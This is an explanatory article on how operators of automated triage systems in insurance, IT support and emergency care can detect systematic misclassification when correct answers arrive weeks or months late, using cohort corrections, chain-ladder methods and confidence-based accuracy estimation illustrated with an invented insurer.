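# Detecting systematic errors in AI triage when the correct answer arrives late

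## How automated triage works and why its mistakes stay hidden

Automated triage uses software to sort incoming cases by urgency, destination or outcome, either before a person fully reviews them or in place of that review. Health insurers use it on claims and on requests for prior authorization, the approval many plans require before paying for a treatment. IT departments use it to send support tickets to the team that can fix the problem. Researchers are testing it on emergency patients, to decide who needs a doctor first. Some systems are statistical formulas that compute a score, and others are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI is already common in health insurance. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas legislature's research staff, cites a survey in which 84% of 93 health insurers used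 AI or machine learning.

Every triage system makes mistakes, and many are hard to see at the time. The correct answer for a case, its ground truth, often depends on an event or an expert judgement that comes weeks or months after the decision. Operators record that answer as a label, which may be wrong. The time between a decision and the arrival of its label is the label delay, and the stretch in which the operator still has no label is the blind period. A system that mishandles every case of a certain kind can do so throughout the blind period without anyone noticing.

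### From request to outcome

A hypothetical health insurer uses a triage system to decide 10,000 prior authorization requests a week. In one request, a doctor's office asks for approval of a scan. The system's input is whatever the office sent, such as a procedure code, a diagnosis, and a few pages of notes. The system uses this input to compute a score, such as the estimated probability that the request fails the coverage rules. It denies the request if the score is above a set threshold and approves it otherwise.

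In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this notation for the sequence: X is the information about the case, R(X) the predicted risk, t the threshold, D the decision and Y the outcome. The simplest rule is to act whenever R(X) > t. An organisation may choose t to fit a budget, or because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the invented insurer lowers t, it will catch more requests that break the rules but also refuse more that meet them. Liu and colleagues keep D separate from Y because the decision can change the outcome, which matters when someone later tries to learn from that outcome.

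A language model may give no score. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a troubleshooting system for telecommunications, prompts the model to write the name of the team responsible for a ticket. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system in which the model selects the guideline a nurse would use and answers the questions in it, instead of assigning a priority directly. On one subset of test cases, models asked directly gave up to 50% of callers too high a priority (overtriage), while the guideline system did so for at most 2%.

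A person may then check the model's output. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, built a model that recommends an action on a warranty claim and leaves the decision to an adjuster. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) proposes that clinicians review urgent messages and those on which the models disagree. Future systems might automatically accept cases that the models agree need only self-care, subject to audit. Under such a scheme, if several models wrongly agree that a message needs only self-care, a person sees it only if the audit selects it.

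Insurers appear more cautious about automating denials than approvals. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memorandum for US insurance regulators, Humphreys (2025) counted 52 companies using or considering AI to approve prior authorizations in individual plans, and 9 using or considering it to deny them. The invented insurer, whose system does both, would belong to the smaller group.

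After a denial, the patient may appeal, pay for the scan, or go without it. If the denial was a mistake, the insurer finds out only if somebody contests it.

### Counting the errors

If every request from one week eventually received a correct label, the insurer could fill in a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with correct answers. Here a denial counts as the "positive" result because it is the action the system takes when it finds a problem.

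| Invented insurer, one week | Request broke the rules | Request met the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 1,800 (true positives) | 200 (false positives: wrongful denials) | 2,000 |
| Approved | 160 (false negatives: wrongful approvals) | 7,840 (true negatives) | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,960 | 8,040 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from these cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (1,800 + 7,840) / 10,000 = 96.4%.
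- Recall is the share of rule-breaking requests that the system denied: 1,800 / 1,960 = 91.8%.
- Specificity is the share of valid requests that it approved: 7,840 / 8,040 = 97.5%.
- Precision is the share of denials that were right: 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%.

The system is therefore 96.4% accurate, even though one denial in ten is wrong. Most requests are valid, so software that approved everything would be 80.4% accurate. A vendor's precision figure also depends on which outcome counts as "positive". If approval were the positive result, the vendor could advertise 98% precision for the same system, because 7,840 of its 8,000 approvals were right.

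At the end of the week, however, the insurer has only the totals on the right, 2,000 denied and 8,000 approved. It cannot fill in the four cells in the middle because it does not yet have the labels.

### Random and systematic error

Some of the 200 wrongful denials will have unrelated causes, such as a smudged fax or an odd phrase in a doctor's note. These errors are random in the sense that they are spread across all kinds of request. Systematic misclassification is error concentrated in a recognisable kind of case, and it recurs until someone removes the cause.

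At the invented insurer, one procedure code accounts for 400 requests and 120 denials a week. If wrongful denials were spread randomly across all denials, about 12 of those 120 would be wrong, and chance would seldom push the number much past 20. In fact, 90 of them (75%) are wrong, compared with roughly 6% of denials under other codes (110 of 1,880). The code makes up 4% of requests but 45% of wrongful denials.

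A random error may disappear when the doctor's office resubmits a patient's request, while a systematic one will usually recur. The insurer also gains more from fixing a systematic error, since a single repair could prevent 90 wrongful denials a week. Removing those 90 errors would raise overall accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.3%, a difference that is easy to overlook on a monthly report.

Tests of real systems show the same pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots chose the right level of urgency in 94.4% of emergency trials, but in only 19.6% of trials at one intermediate level, where uniform guessing would have scored 25%. Four of the chatbots got none of the 28 intermediate cases right. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which covers 10,030 emergency cases, found the problem at the most urgent of the five levels of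 the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale. One model gave too low a priority to (undertriaged) 67.1% of the 1,185 cases at that level, and another undertriaged 85.1%. Any mistake at the top level must be undertriage, but that does not explain why mistakes were so frequent. The first model was almost always off by a single level, while the second placed 45.1% of these patients at least two levels too low.

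Comparing overall error rates between groups can miss systematic errors. Liu and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but its errors for Black defendants were more likely to be scores that were too high than its errors for white defendants were. An operator looking for systematic errors therefore has to split the results by kind of case and by direction of error.

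### Who supplies the correct answer, and when

In insurance, the answer usually comes from an appeal. According to the US government's guide *Internal appeals*, a patient has 180 days to contest a denial. The insurer then has 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient has not yet received, or 60 days if the patient has already received it. A denied scan can therefore wait 210 days, or 30 weeks, for its label, even when everyone meets the deadlines. In that time, the faulty procedure code at the invented insurer would produce 2,700 wrongful denials. Further appeals take longer. CMS's *Medicare Managed Care (Part C)*, a federal flow chart of the appeals process for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, shows no statutory time limit for a decision by a judge or, at the next level, by the Medicare Appeals Council.

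When an IT ticket is sent to the wrong team, that team is the first to find out. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research and practice, describes how a ticket sent to a group that can't solve it may pass through a long series of other groups before it closes. In emergency care, a clinician may re-rate the patient, or the course of the illness may show whether the first rating was right. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, lists critical care, deterioration, hospital admission and death among the outcomes researchers use to judge triage.

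| | Insurance claims | IT tickets | Emergency intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether the request met the coverage rules | The team able to solve the problem | How urgently the patient needed care on arrival |
| Who reveals it | The patient or doctor who appeals, then the reviewer who decides the appeal | The team that receives the ticket and either solves it or passes it on | A clinician who re-rates the patient, or the course of the illness |
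| How long it takes | Up to 210 days for care not yet received and 240 days for care received; more at higher levels | Until the ticket closes, which each wrong transfer postpones | From the first examination to the end of the hospital stay or a later follow-up |
| Errors nobody reports | Wrongful denials without an appeal; wrongful approvals | Tickets that the wrong team patches up; users who give up | Long waits that happened to do no visible harm; patients who left; patients seen sooner than necessary |

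The errors in the bottom row are the most troublesome for an operator because they produce no complaints or transfers. A week without either may mean that the system is working well or that the people affected have stopped asking.

### Late, missing, selected and wrong labels

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) sort label delays into immediate, delayed and infinite, where infinite means the label never arrives. These categories are too coarse for triage, because a label can fail to arrive for different reasons, and one that does arrive can be misleading.

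A late label does eventually arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual wait at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. The operator can wait, or can adjust the error count statistically for outcomes still to come. It should not count a decision as correct just because no error has been reported yet, since a denial that has gone two weeks without an appeal may still turn out to be wrongful.

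A missing label never arrives, because nobody takes the step that would produce it. KFF, a US health policy research group, counted about 85 million denied in-network claims on the federal insurance marketplace and 262,982 appeals, or roughly three for every thousand denials, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Many of the denials that were not appealed were probably justified, but the appeal figures don't show how many. The remedy is to have qualified reviewers decide a random sample of cases again.

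Selective labels exist only for cases that received a certain treatment. No patient appeals an approval, so the 160 wrongful approvals at the invented insurer would stay out of its appeal data even if every refused patient appealed. Liu and colleagues give the standard example of bail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the court never learns whether that person would have turned up. Emergency care has a similar problem because prompt treatment may prevent the collapse that would have confirmed the patient was urgent. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. For claims, reviewers can examine approvals as well as denials. Where treatment changes the outcome, the operator also has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

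Labels can also be wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed in 2025. KFF notes that the original request may only have lacked documents, in which case the denial could have been right on the evidence available. Experts also disagree about the correct label. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same urgency level as the physician for 53.1% of children. The study treated the physician's rating as correct, so a system trained on the nurses' ratings would score much worse against that standard than against the ratings it learned from.

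Some wrong labels come from using a proxy, an observable event that stands in for the true answer. Liu and colleagues describe a program that used patients' future costs as a proxy for their health needs. Its predictions seemed equally reliable across racial groups when judged against costs. But Black patients tended to incur lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to care, and direct measures of health revealed a large disparity. Ticket routing carries a similar risk. *TeleDoCTR* trains on the team recorded for each past ticket, so if dispatchers regularly chose the wrong team and nobody corrected the record, the model would learn to repeat the mistake and would appear accurate when tested on the same records. More labels of the same kind would reinforce the error, so the operator needs a better measure or several independent reviewers.

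The problem an operator faces is not always obvious. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. The tool may have overrated their urgency, or the patients may have ignored its advice or gone to a hospital outside the study's records.

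### Three kinds of drift

A system that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate because its surroundings change. The three kinds of change differ in how much an operator can see before labels arrive.

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. For example, an insurer takes on a large employer with an older workforce, and requests for joint surgery become more common. The coverage rules stay the same, but the system now handles more cases of a kind it rarely handled before. The operator can see this change in the requests themselves.

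A change in base rates, P(Y), is a change in how common each correct answer is. During a severe flu season, a larger share of the people arriving at an emergency department may be seriously ill. A score that used to mean a one-in-ten chance of an emergency now means a higher chance, so a threshold set in a quiet month leaves more urgent patients waiting. Staff may notice that the system flags more people, but the increase in flags only partly shows how far the true share has risen.

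Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same inputs, or formally a change in P(Y|X). Suppose a company moves responsibility for payroll logins from its service desk to its finance systems team. Employees write the same tickets as before, and the software still sends them all to the service desk, which is now the wrong team.

Solozobov tested whether monitoring without labels can detect such changes by adding artificial drift to a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. The monitoring detected covariate drift every time. It missed concept drift whenever the inputs stayed the same, and no refinement of the method would have helped, because data without labels look identical before and after the change. In the regulators' survey that Humphreys summarised, 63 health insurers said they test their models for drift and 25 said they do not. If an insurer's test checks only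 incoming requests and not outcomes, it would not reveal that a coverage rule had changed and the system was still applying the old one.

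## Measuring errors while outcomes are still arriving

A simple error dashboard divides the number of errors found so far in each week's decisions by the number of decisions made that week. The most recent weeks tend to look best because there has been the least time to find their errors.

The invented insurer denies 2,000 requests a week, 200 of them wrongly. Assume for now that every wrongful denial comes to light within 30 weeks, though in practice many never do. The table below uses an invented pattern of appeals, and the system's true error rate is the same in every row.

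| Weeks since the decision | Share of wrongful denials known, F(t) | Known wrongful denials | Rate on the dashboard | Corrected count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 16 | 0.8% | 200 | 48 |
| 4 | 20% | 40 | 2.0% | 200 | 28 |
| 8 | 45% | 90 | 4.5% | 200 | 16 |
| 12 | 65% | 130 | 6.5% | 200 | 10 |
| 20 | 90% | 180 | 9.0% | 200 | 5 |
| 30 | 100% | 200 | 10.0% | 200 | 0 |

A manager who looked only at the dashboard rate would think wrongful denials had fallen from 10% to under 1% in about half a year. Next month, the dashboard will show higher rates for the same weeks and low rates for the newest ones.

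The insurer could instead count errors in the week it discovers them. That removes the false improvement, but each weekly total then mixes decisions made over the previous 30 weeks. If the faulty procedure code had started causing wrongful denials four weeks ago, the insurer would have discovered only 18 of the first week's 90 by now, spread across four weekly totals of more than 100 each.

### Dividing by the share already known

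The remedy has three steps:

1. Group decisions by the week in which the system made them. Each group is a cohort.
2. Take cohorts old enough for all their errors to have surfaced, and calculate F(t), the share of those errors that the insurer knew about t weeks after the decision. This is the maturity curve.
3. Divide the number of known errors in a recent cohort by F(t) for its present age.

For the four-week-old cohort, the corrected number of wrongful denials is 40 / 0.20 = 200. The corrected rate is therefore 10%, compared with a raw rate of 2%.

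This estimate is uncertain because chance affects how many errors surface early. If each of N errors independently has a probability F of being known by now, the standard error of the corrected count is √(N(1 − F)/F). At four weeks that is √(200 × 0.8/0.2), or about 28 cases, so a 95% range runs from roughly 145 to 255. The curve is also an estimate, but if the insurer bases it on ten old cohorts with 2,000 errors between them, the standard error rises only to about 30. It would rise further if errors surfaced in batches, for instance because one hospital sends all its appeals together.

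Waiting makes the estimate more precise. By week 12 the standard error is down to 10 cases, but in those eight extra weeks the faulty code has produced another 720 wrongful denials.

### The chain-ladder method

Insurance actuaries have long handled the same problem with claim payments. A car accident this year may lead to payments for several years, and the insurer has to estimate the total now. The usual tool is the chain-ladder method. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 90% of insurers relied mainly on this method or its variants.

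Richman and Wüthrich (2026) give the formulas for the method in *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*. C(i, j) is the total paid on cohort i after j periods. The development factor f(j) measures growth from period j to period j+1. It is the sum of C(i, j+1) over all cohorts that have reached period j+1, divided by the sum of C(i, j) over the same cohorts. To predict a cohort's final total, the actuary multiplies its latest total by all the remaining factors.

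With wrongful denials in place of payments, the table gives factors of 2.25 (from week 4 to week 8), 1.44, 1.38 and 1.11. Multiplying by their product, 5, is the same as dividing by 0.20. Chain-ladder has the practical advantage of also using incomplete cohorts. A 12-week-old cohort already shows how fast errors surfaced between weeks 4 and 8, so the estimate reflects recent changes in the appeal process sooner. Richman and Wüthrich show that an actuary can also project each cohort straight to its final total and get exactly the same prediction.

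The method assumes that the expected growth from one period to the next is the same multiple for every cohort. Richman and Wüthrich take this assumption from the actuary Thomas Mack's model.

Chain-ladder is also closely related to survival analysis, which studies the time until an event when some events have not happened yet. An insurer that simply averages the delays of its known errors will underestimate the typical delay, because slow appeals from recent weeks are still missing, a problem statisticians call right truncation. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) describes the usual solution, which is to run time backwards. The insurer calculates what share of the errors known by week 8 surfaced after week 4 (here 50 of 90). This requires only errors that have already surfaced, provided the cohorts are at least eight weeks old. The development factors are estimates of such a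 backwards rate. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) uses the same reversal to predict how many accidents policyholders have not yet reported.

### Telling a correct decision from an early one

Online advertisers face a similar problem. A person may buy a product up to a month after clicking an advertisement, so a system that learns from recent clicks will treat late buyers as people who never buy. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that predicts the delay, which helps determine whether someone who has not bought should count as a non-buyer or whether it is too early to tell.

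The same reasoning applies to denials. Let p be the probability that a denial is wrongful. After t weeks without a successful appeal, the probability that it is wrongful is p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)). For an average denial at the invented insurer, p is 10%, and the probability falls only to 8.2% after four weeks without a successful appeal. For a denial under the faulty code, p is 75%, and the probability falls to 71% after four weeks and is still 23% after 20. The formula gives the insurer a probability for each case, whereas chain-ladder gives only a total.

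Chapelle's model assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a purchase still to come is equally likely to happen on any given day, however long the wait so far. *Display advertising* (2017) pointed out that nobody knew how well the method worked when delays were not exponential. According to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of purchases in a data set from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, and the rest were spread evenly over the 30-day period. An exponential curve fitted to that first day would place 99% of purchases within five days. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead, and predicted purchases better than the exponential model on real data. Delays in appeals are unlikely to be exponential either, because they depend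 on filing and decision deadlines, so an insurer should estimate the shape of the curve from old cohorts.

### When appeals slow down

All of these corrections assume that errors surface as quickly now as they did in the past. Suppose the insurer's appeals department falls behind, and only 10% of 200 wrongful denials surface by week four. The insurer knows of 20, divides by the old figure of 0.20, and estimates that there were 100. The calculated standard error is 20, so the 95% range is about 60 to 140, and the true figure lies far outside it. The insurer would probably conclude that its system had improved.

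Conversely, if a new online form doubled the speed of appeals, the corrected estimate would be 400 wrongful denials when the true number was still 200.

Such changes are common in advertising. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time.

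The insurer cannot tell from the week-four count which explanation is right, because 20 known errors could be 20% of 100 or 10% of 200. It can learn more by splitting the delay into stages. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues do this by multiplying the probability that someone has reported a claim by the probability that the insurer has then paid it. Suppose that patients normally contest half of the wrongful denials within four weeks, and the insurer has decided 40% of those appeals by then, so the usual share of errors known at week four is 20%. If the insurer has decided only 20% of the appeals, the appeals department's records will show a growing backlog. If patients are taking longer to file, no internal record shows it directly, and the insurer has to wait until the cohort is older. Growth in the count between weeks 4 and 8 well above the usual factor of 2.25 would then be a warning of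 late filing.

Actuaries sometimes make such estimates less sensitive to changes in reporting delay by using the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, published in 1972. It adds the number of late errors expected in advance to the number already known. If the insurer expects 200 wrongful denials a week, it would estimate 20 + 0.8 × 200 = 180 after the slowdown, much closer to the truth than 100. But it would also estimate 180 if the system had improved and was making only 100 errors. The method gives less weight to new evidence, so its estimates are steadier but it is poor at detecting sudden changes.

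### When difficult cases take longest

Delays may also differ between cases in the same week. Suppose appeals under the faulty code need extra medical evidence, so that 9 of its 90 wrongful denials are known by week four, compared with 31 of the other 110. The total is still 40, and dividing by 0.20 still gives the correct 200. But if the insurer applies the same curve to each group, it estimates 155 wrongful denials elsewhere and only 45 under the faulty code, half the true number.

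Separate curves for different kinds of case would fix this. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues offer a more general solution. They treat the known claims as a sample of all claims and weight each one by the inverse of its probability of being known by now. A wrongful denial with a 10% chance of having surfaced counts as ten, and one with a 50% chance counts as two. They prove that chain-ladder is the special case in which claims of the same age have the same chance of being known. The insurer still needs enough old cases of each kind to estimate these chances.

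The delay can also depend on the answer itself. Some operators calculate the error rate only from cases that already have a label, which works if right and wrong decisions are labelled equally fast. Suppose the insurer confirms half of its 1,800 correct denials within four weeks but identifies only 40 of the 200 wrongful ones, because disputed cases take longer. Wrongful denials then make up 4.3% of the 940 labelled denials, while the true rate is 10%. Dividing each group's labelled count by the share of that group labelled so far (900 by 0.5 and 40 by 0.2) recovers the correct totals, but applying one delay curve to both groups would not.

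### Counting pending cases by their probabilities

An operator can make a provisional entry for every case that has no label yet, instead of scaling up the known errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) does this with the system's own probabilities. If the system denies a request and gives it an 88% chance of breaking the rules, the request counts as 0.88 of a true positive and 0.12 of a false positive. When the label arrives, the software replaces the two fractions with the real result.

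The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 88% of the cases given a probability of 88% break the rules. Raw scores are often overconfident, so Prati and de Faria adjust them using labels that have already arrived. If slow cases differ from fast ones, the adjustment will be skewed toward the fast ones. The method also works poorly when labels take longer to arrive than the period being measured, because the estimate then consists almost entirely of the system's own probabilities. An insurer that used a four-week window while appeals took up to 30 weeks would have this problem.

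Prati and de Faria tested the method on real credit card transactions and network attack records, with simulated delays. Every case the system approved eventually received a label, but only a random 10% of flagged cases did. The table gives each measure's average error over 15 runs, relative to its value when every label was available immediately. "Delayed" means that labels arrived after an average of 300 further cases.

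| Data | Recall: known labels only | Recall: corrected | Precision: known labels only | Precision: corrected | Specificity: known labels only | Specificity: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | −0.426 | −0.010 | 0.000 | −0.001 | +0.221 | 0.000 |
| Card fraud, delayed | −0.416 | −0.140 | 0.000 | −0.005 | +0.183 | −0.001 |
| Network attacks, no delay | −0.235 | −0.004 | −0.001 | −0.089 | +0.036 | −0.074 |
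| Network attacks, delayed | −0.248 | −0.004 | 0.000 | −0.090 | +0.029 | −0.074 |

The correction recovered recall for network attacks and undelayed card fraud, and removed about two thirds of the error in recall for delayed card fraud. It made precision estimates worse than using known labels alone. Precision concerns only flagged cases, and the random 10% already represented those fairly. The correction filled in the other 90% with probabilities that were slightly off. In one run on the network data, they averaged 0.862, while the true share of attacks was 0.960. The precision error of −0.005 for delayed card fraud is large relative to the true precision of about 0.007. Specificity estimates improved greatly for card fraud but not for network attacks.

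Prati and de Faria also simulated a delay that depended on the answer, with fraud confirmed after 60 steps and legitimate cases after 5. In a single run, measured recall was 0.859 when true recall was 0.711. That gap may be mostly chance, because recall depends only on the actual fraud cases, and a delay they all share should not change it much on average. In 200 runs of a similar simulation, recall estimated from the known labels was only 0.003 too low, while the corrected estimate was 0.055 too high. An operator should therefore test any such correction on old cohorts first, by hiding the labels that arrived after week four and comparing the estimate with the final count. Prati and de Faria's framework also distinguishes a change in base rates from worse classification.

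Some systems keep learning while cases await their outcomes, and could now correctly decide a case they first got wrong. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, found that deciding waiting cases again made up for the losses caused by delay when the data were drifting, but had no effect when the data were stable. An insurer that measures wrongful denials should still score the original decision, since the patient received that one.

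### How many cases a system needs to learn from

Late labels also slow the repair of a faulty system, because the operator has fewer examples to retrain it on. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) examines how many more cases a learning system needs when labels arrive late and the operator stops waiting after a window W. The answer uses the Delay Complexity Dimension (DCD), defined as d/η(W). The VC dimension d is a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is, equal to the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. The effective coverage η(W) is the share of the information in the labels that reaches the operator within the window.

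Gaikwad proves that on some problems, every learning method needs a number of cases at least proportional to DCD/ε², where ε is how much worse the result may be than the best available rule. If 20% of labels arrive in time and the delay carries no other information, the system needs five times as many cases as it would with immediate labels. Halving ε quadruples the requirement.

The delay often carries information, because a label that hasn't arrived yet is more likely to be one answer than another. In one simulation, Gaikwad fixed the share of labels arriving in time at 50% and varied only how informative the delays were. The theory predicted that the most informative delays would reduce the number of cases needed by a factor of 1.73, and the measured factor was 1.87. At one level of accuracy, the number needed fell from 3,200 to 1,600. Delays can also mislead, and when one answer is much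 rarer than the other, effective coverage can fall below the share of labels that have arrived.

Ordinary operators cannot yet achieve these savings. The method that achieved them used the true probability of each answer for an unlabelled case, which a real insurer would have to estimate. Gaikwad's proof that a method can match the lower bound also covers only problems in which the two answers are about equally common. At the invented insurer, 90% of denials are correct, and it is not yet known whether a method can match the bound when the answers are that unbalanced.

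Retraining as early as possible can also be a mistake. Gaikwad simulated labels that were often wrong at first but became more reliable with time, with a fixed deadline for collecting data. The excess error fell from 0.068 with immediate labels to almost zero after a moderate wait, then rose again because longer waits left too few cases. An insurer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to retrain on first-level appeal decisions, some of which a later reviewer will overturn.

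## Estimating accuracy before any outcome is known

The corrections for late labels scale up the errors found so far. On the day of a decision, none have been found, so F(t) is zero and the insurer has nothing to scale up. But it has the requests, the system's decisions and the scores behind them, and several methods use these to look for signs of error or estimate accuracy during the blind period. All of these methods assume something about how new cases resemble older ones whose answers are known.

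### Changes in inputs and scores

The simplest check compares this week's cases with those from a reference period. The operator sorts cases into bands, for instance by score or procedure code, and calculates the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period, and aᵢ is the share now. The index is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Financial firms usually treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, although Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

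PSI can stay low during a harmful change. Suppose the faulty procedure code at the invented insurer grows from 4% to 8% of the 10,000 weekly requests, raising wrongful denials from 200 to about 285 a week. With two bands, one for the faulty code and one for everything else, PSI is only about 0.03. The code would have to reach about 17% of requests before PSI passed 0.2.

Drift detection can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. If the insurer takes on a large employer whose staff mostly need procedures that the system handles well, PSI may jump while accuracy improves. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) concludes that drift detection does not adequately measure how a shift affects performance.

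### Disagreement between models

An operator can also run a second model on the same cases. When there are only two possible answers and the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the second model disagrees with the insurer's system on 500 requests, the two have made at least 500 errors between them. The total is higher if there are requests that both got wrong.

Those shared errors are often systematic. If the insurer trained both models on the same past decisions, both may wrongly deny the same 90 requests under the faulty code, and the models would not disagree on any of them. Solozobov notes this blind spot and the expense of maintaining several models.

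### Averaging the model's confidence

Neither check gives an accuracy figure. Confidence-based performance estimation does, provided that the system's confidence is calibrated.

Let cᵢ be the system's confidence in decision i, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. If confidence is calibrated, the expected value of Zᵢ is cᵢ. The expected number of right decisions is the sum of the confidences, and the expected accuracy is their mean:

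expected accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The same reasoning gives the confusion matrix, using the fractions that Prati and de Faria apply to pending cases. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas, which NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, uses. Each approved request adds its probability of breaking the rules to the false negatives and the remaining probability to the true negatives.

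Take three requests with confidence 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, where the system denies the first and third and approves the second.

| Decision | Confidence | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Deny | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.35 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

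The estimated accuracy is 2.35 / 3, or 78.3%. The estimated precision is 1.55 / 2, or 77.5%, and the estimated recall is 1.55 / 1.75, or 88.6%.

With only three cases, the real accuracy may be very different from the estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that all three decisions are right and a 10% chance that at least two are wrong. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025) treats each cell of the matrix as a random quantity and derives confidence intervals for the measures calculated from it. For 10,000 requests with the same mix of confidences, the 95% range would be only about 0.8 percentage points either side of 78.3%. That range allows for chance but not for poor calibration. If every confidence were five points too high, the estimate would also be five points too high, and the narrow range would make it look more reliable than it is.

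### Errors that average out

A system's confidence can be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of case. Suppose the invented insurer's system attaches 90% confidence to every denial. Since 1,800 of its 2,000 denials are right, its confidence is calibrated overall, and the method correctly estimates 200 wrongful denials. But it estimates 12 under the faulty code, where there are 90, and 188 under the other codes, where there are 110.

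If the faulty code then doubles its share of requests, the estimated total becomes wrong too. The system now makes about 2,042 denials, and the method estimates that 204 are wrongful when about 285 are. Calibration has deteriorated under covariate drift. If the insurer knows the kinds of case, it can correct the estimate by reweighting its old labelled cases to match the new mix, counting each case under the faulty code twice and each of the others slightly less than once. This gives the correct 285, as long as the old data include enough cases of every kind and the correct answers have not changed.

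Another remedy is to calibrate each kind of case separately. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) do this for image categories in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They explain that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones, and that a single correction for all categories can make this worse. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each category and combines several measures of confidence. It reduced the error in performance estimates by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world image classification tasks.

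For the insurer, a separate correction for the faulty code would lower confidence in its denials from 90% to 25%. But calculating that correction requires old labels for the code, which would already have revealed the fault.

### Counting cases above a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy on new cases as the share whose confidence is above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using old labelled cases, so that the share of those cases above it equals the share the model got right.

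The invented insurer's accuracy is 96.4%, so it would choose a threshold with 360 of 10,000 old requests below it. If 500 of 10,000 requests fall below it in a later week, the estimated accuracy is 95%. The number of old requests below the threshold has to match the number that the system got wrong, but they need not be the same requests.

With a threshold of 0.70, the estimate for the three requests in the table would be 67%, because two of them are above it. Averaging their confidences gave 78.3%. An advantage of the threshold method is that it doesn't require calibrated confidence. If a model exaggerates all its confidences but preserves their order, the threshold moves with them and the estimate stays the same. But the method ignores how far each confidence is from the threshold, and it would count a denial made with 90% confidence under the faulty code as correct.

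Garg and colleagues found that the method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across image and language data sets. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two possible answers on synthetic data under covariate drift. The plain average of the models' confidences beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking varied greatly from case to case. An operator can compare the methods on its own old cohorts, where it knows the true accuracy.

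### Predicting errors with a second model

A model may be confident even when it is wrong, so its confidence cannot reveal every error. Researchers at Mastercard therefore trained a second model, or meta-model, to predict the errors of a payment fraud model. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the system, PRODEM, in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. The meta-model receives the same inputs as the fraud model and learns from labelled cases both to imitate the fraud model's output and to estimate the probability that the output is wrong.

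If this probability passes a threshold, PRODEM counts a flagged transaction as a false positive and an unflagged one as a false negative. It raises an alert when, for example, estimated false positives exceed 1.25 times their starting level.

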